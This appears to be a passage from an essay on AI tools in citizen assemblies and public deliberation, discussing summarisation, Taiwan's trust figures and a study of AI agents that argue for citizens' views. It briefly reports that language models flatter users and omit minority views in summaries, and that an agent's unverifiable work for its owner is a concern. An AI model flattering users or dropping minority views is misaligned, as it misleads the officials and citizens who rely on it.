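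Software could take over some of this work by prompting people to reflect before they comment, grouping thousands of contributions into themes, translating between languages and keeping discussions civil. The main cost of each extra participant would then be computing power, and Enríquez and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model of a given quality falls roughly tenfold each year. Part of this already seems practical, judging by Stanford's automated platform. Translation and summaries would be useful to the Citizens' Track if hundreds of groups sent reports in dozens of languages.

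The best-known advocate of digital participation is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. According to Rose, Tang found that digital tools, combined with changes in the government's values and communication, raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Tang's view is attractive because it treats participation as a way for a distrusted government to recover. The tools may have helped, but nobody can attribute the 61-point rise to them, because in those years protesters also occupied parliament (2014), voters replaced the governing party (2016), and Taiwan handled the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic unusually well. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang by making a more modest case for going beyond polls, which indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals.

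Enríquez and colleagues also warn that language models lean towards Western values, tend to flatter their users and often leave minority views out of summaries. Suppose 10,000 people send in comments and 300 of them worry about losing control of AI. A summary of the main themes could easily omit those 300, and an official who read only the summary would not know about their concern. Enríquez and colleagues would keep AI separate from formal decisions. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) similarly recommends that AI support participation rather than replace it.

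Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system that comes closer to replacing citizens in the discussion. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. They had 746 people divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion themselves, by sending an agent, or by giving their views to a single AI that decided alone.

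Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they liked the single AI least. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But direct discussion meant one person talking with four AI agents, so the experiment can't show how the agents compare with a conversation among people.

In almost 6,000 further discussions, with simulated people, agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence, while agents that ran on a model from the French company Mistral had less. These results complicate any plan to use agents to give citizens an equal say. A participant who knew about them would tell her agent to write at length and cooperate less. If everyone did the same, nobody would gain an advantage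 and the discussion would get worse.

People who send an agent also miss much of what deliberation is for. The human participants changed their views more when they joined the discussion than when an agent spoke for them. Someone represented by an agent doesn't hear a nurse explain why she would accept more risk for faster medicines, and has less reason to accept a result they disagree with. Perhaps 10,000 agents would represent public opinion very accurately, but a good survey can do that too.

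Anthis and colleagues identify one task that agents might do better than people. Some decisions depend on information that companies and governments can't release, such as exactly how a model could help somebody make a weapon. An agent could read the secret evidence and apply its owner's values to it. In the example of the delayed model, it could check whether the specialists' estimate of the risk was believable without revealing anything dangerous. But the owner couldn't check the agent's work, and the agent would probably run on a model from one of the companies that wanted to avoid the delay.
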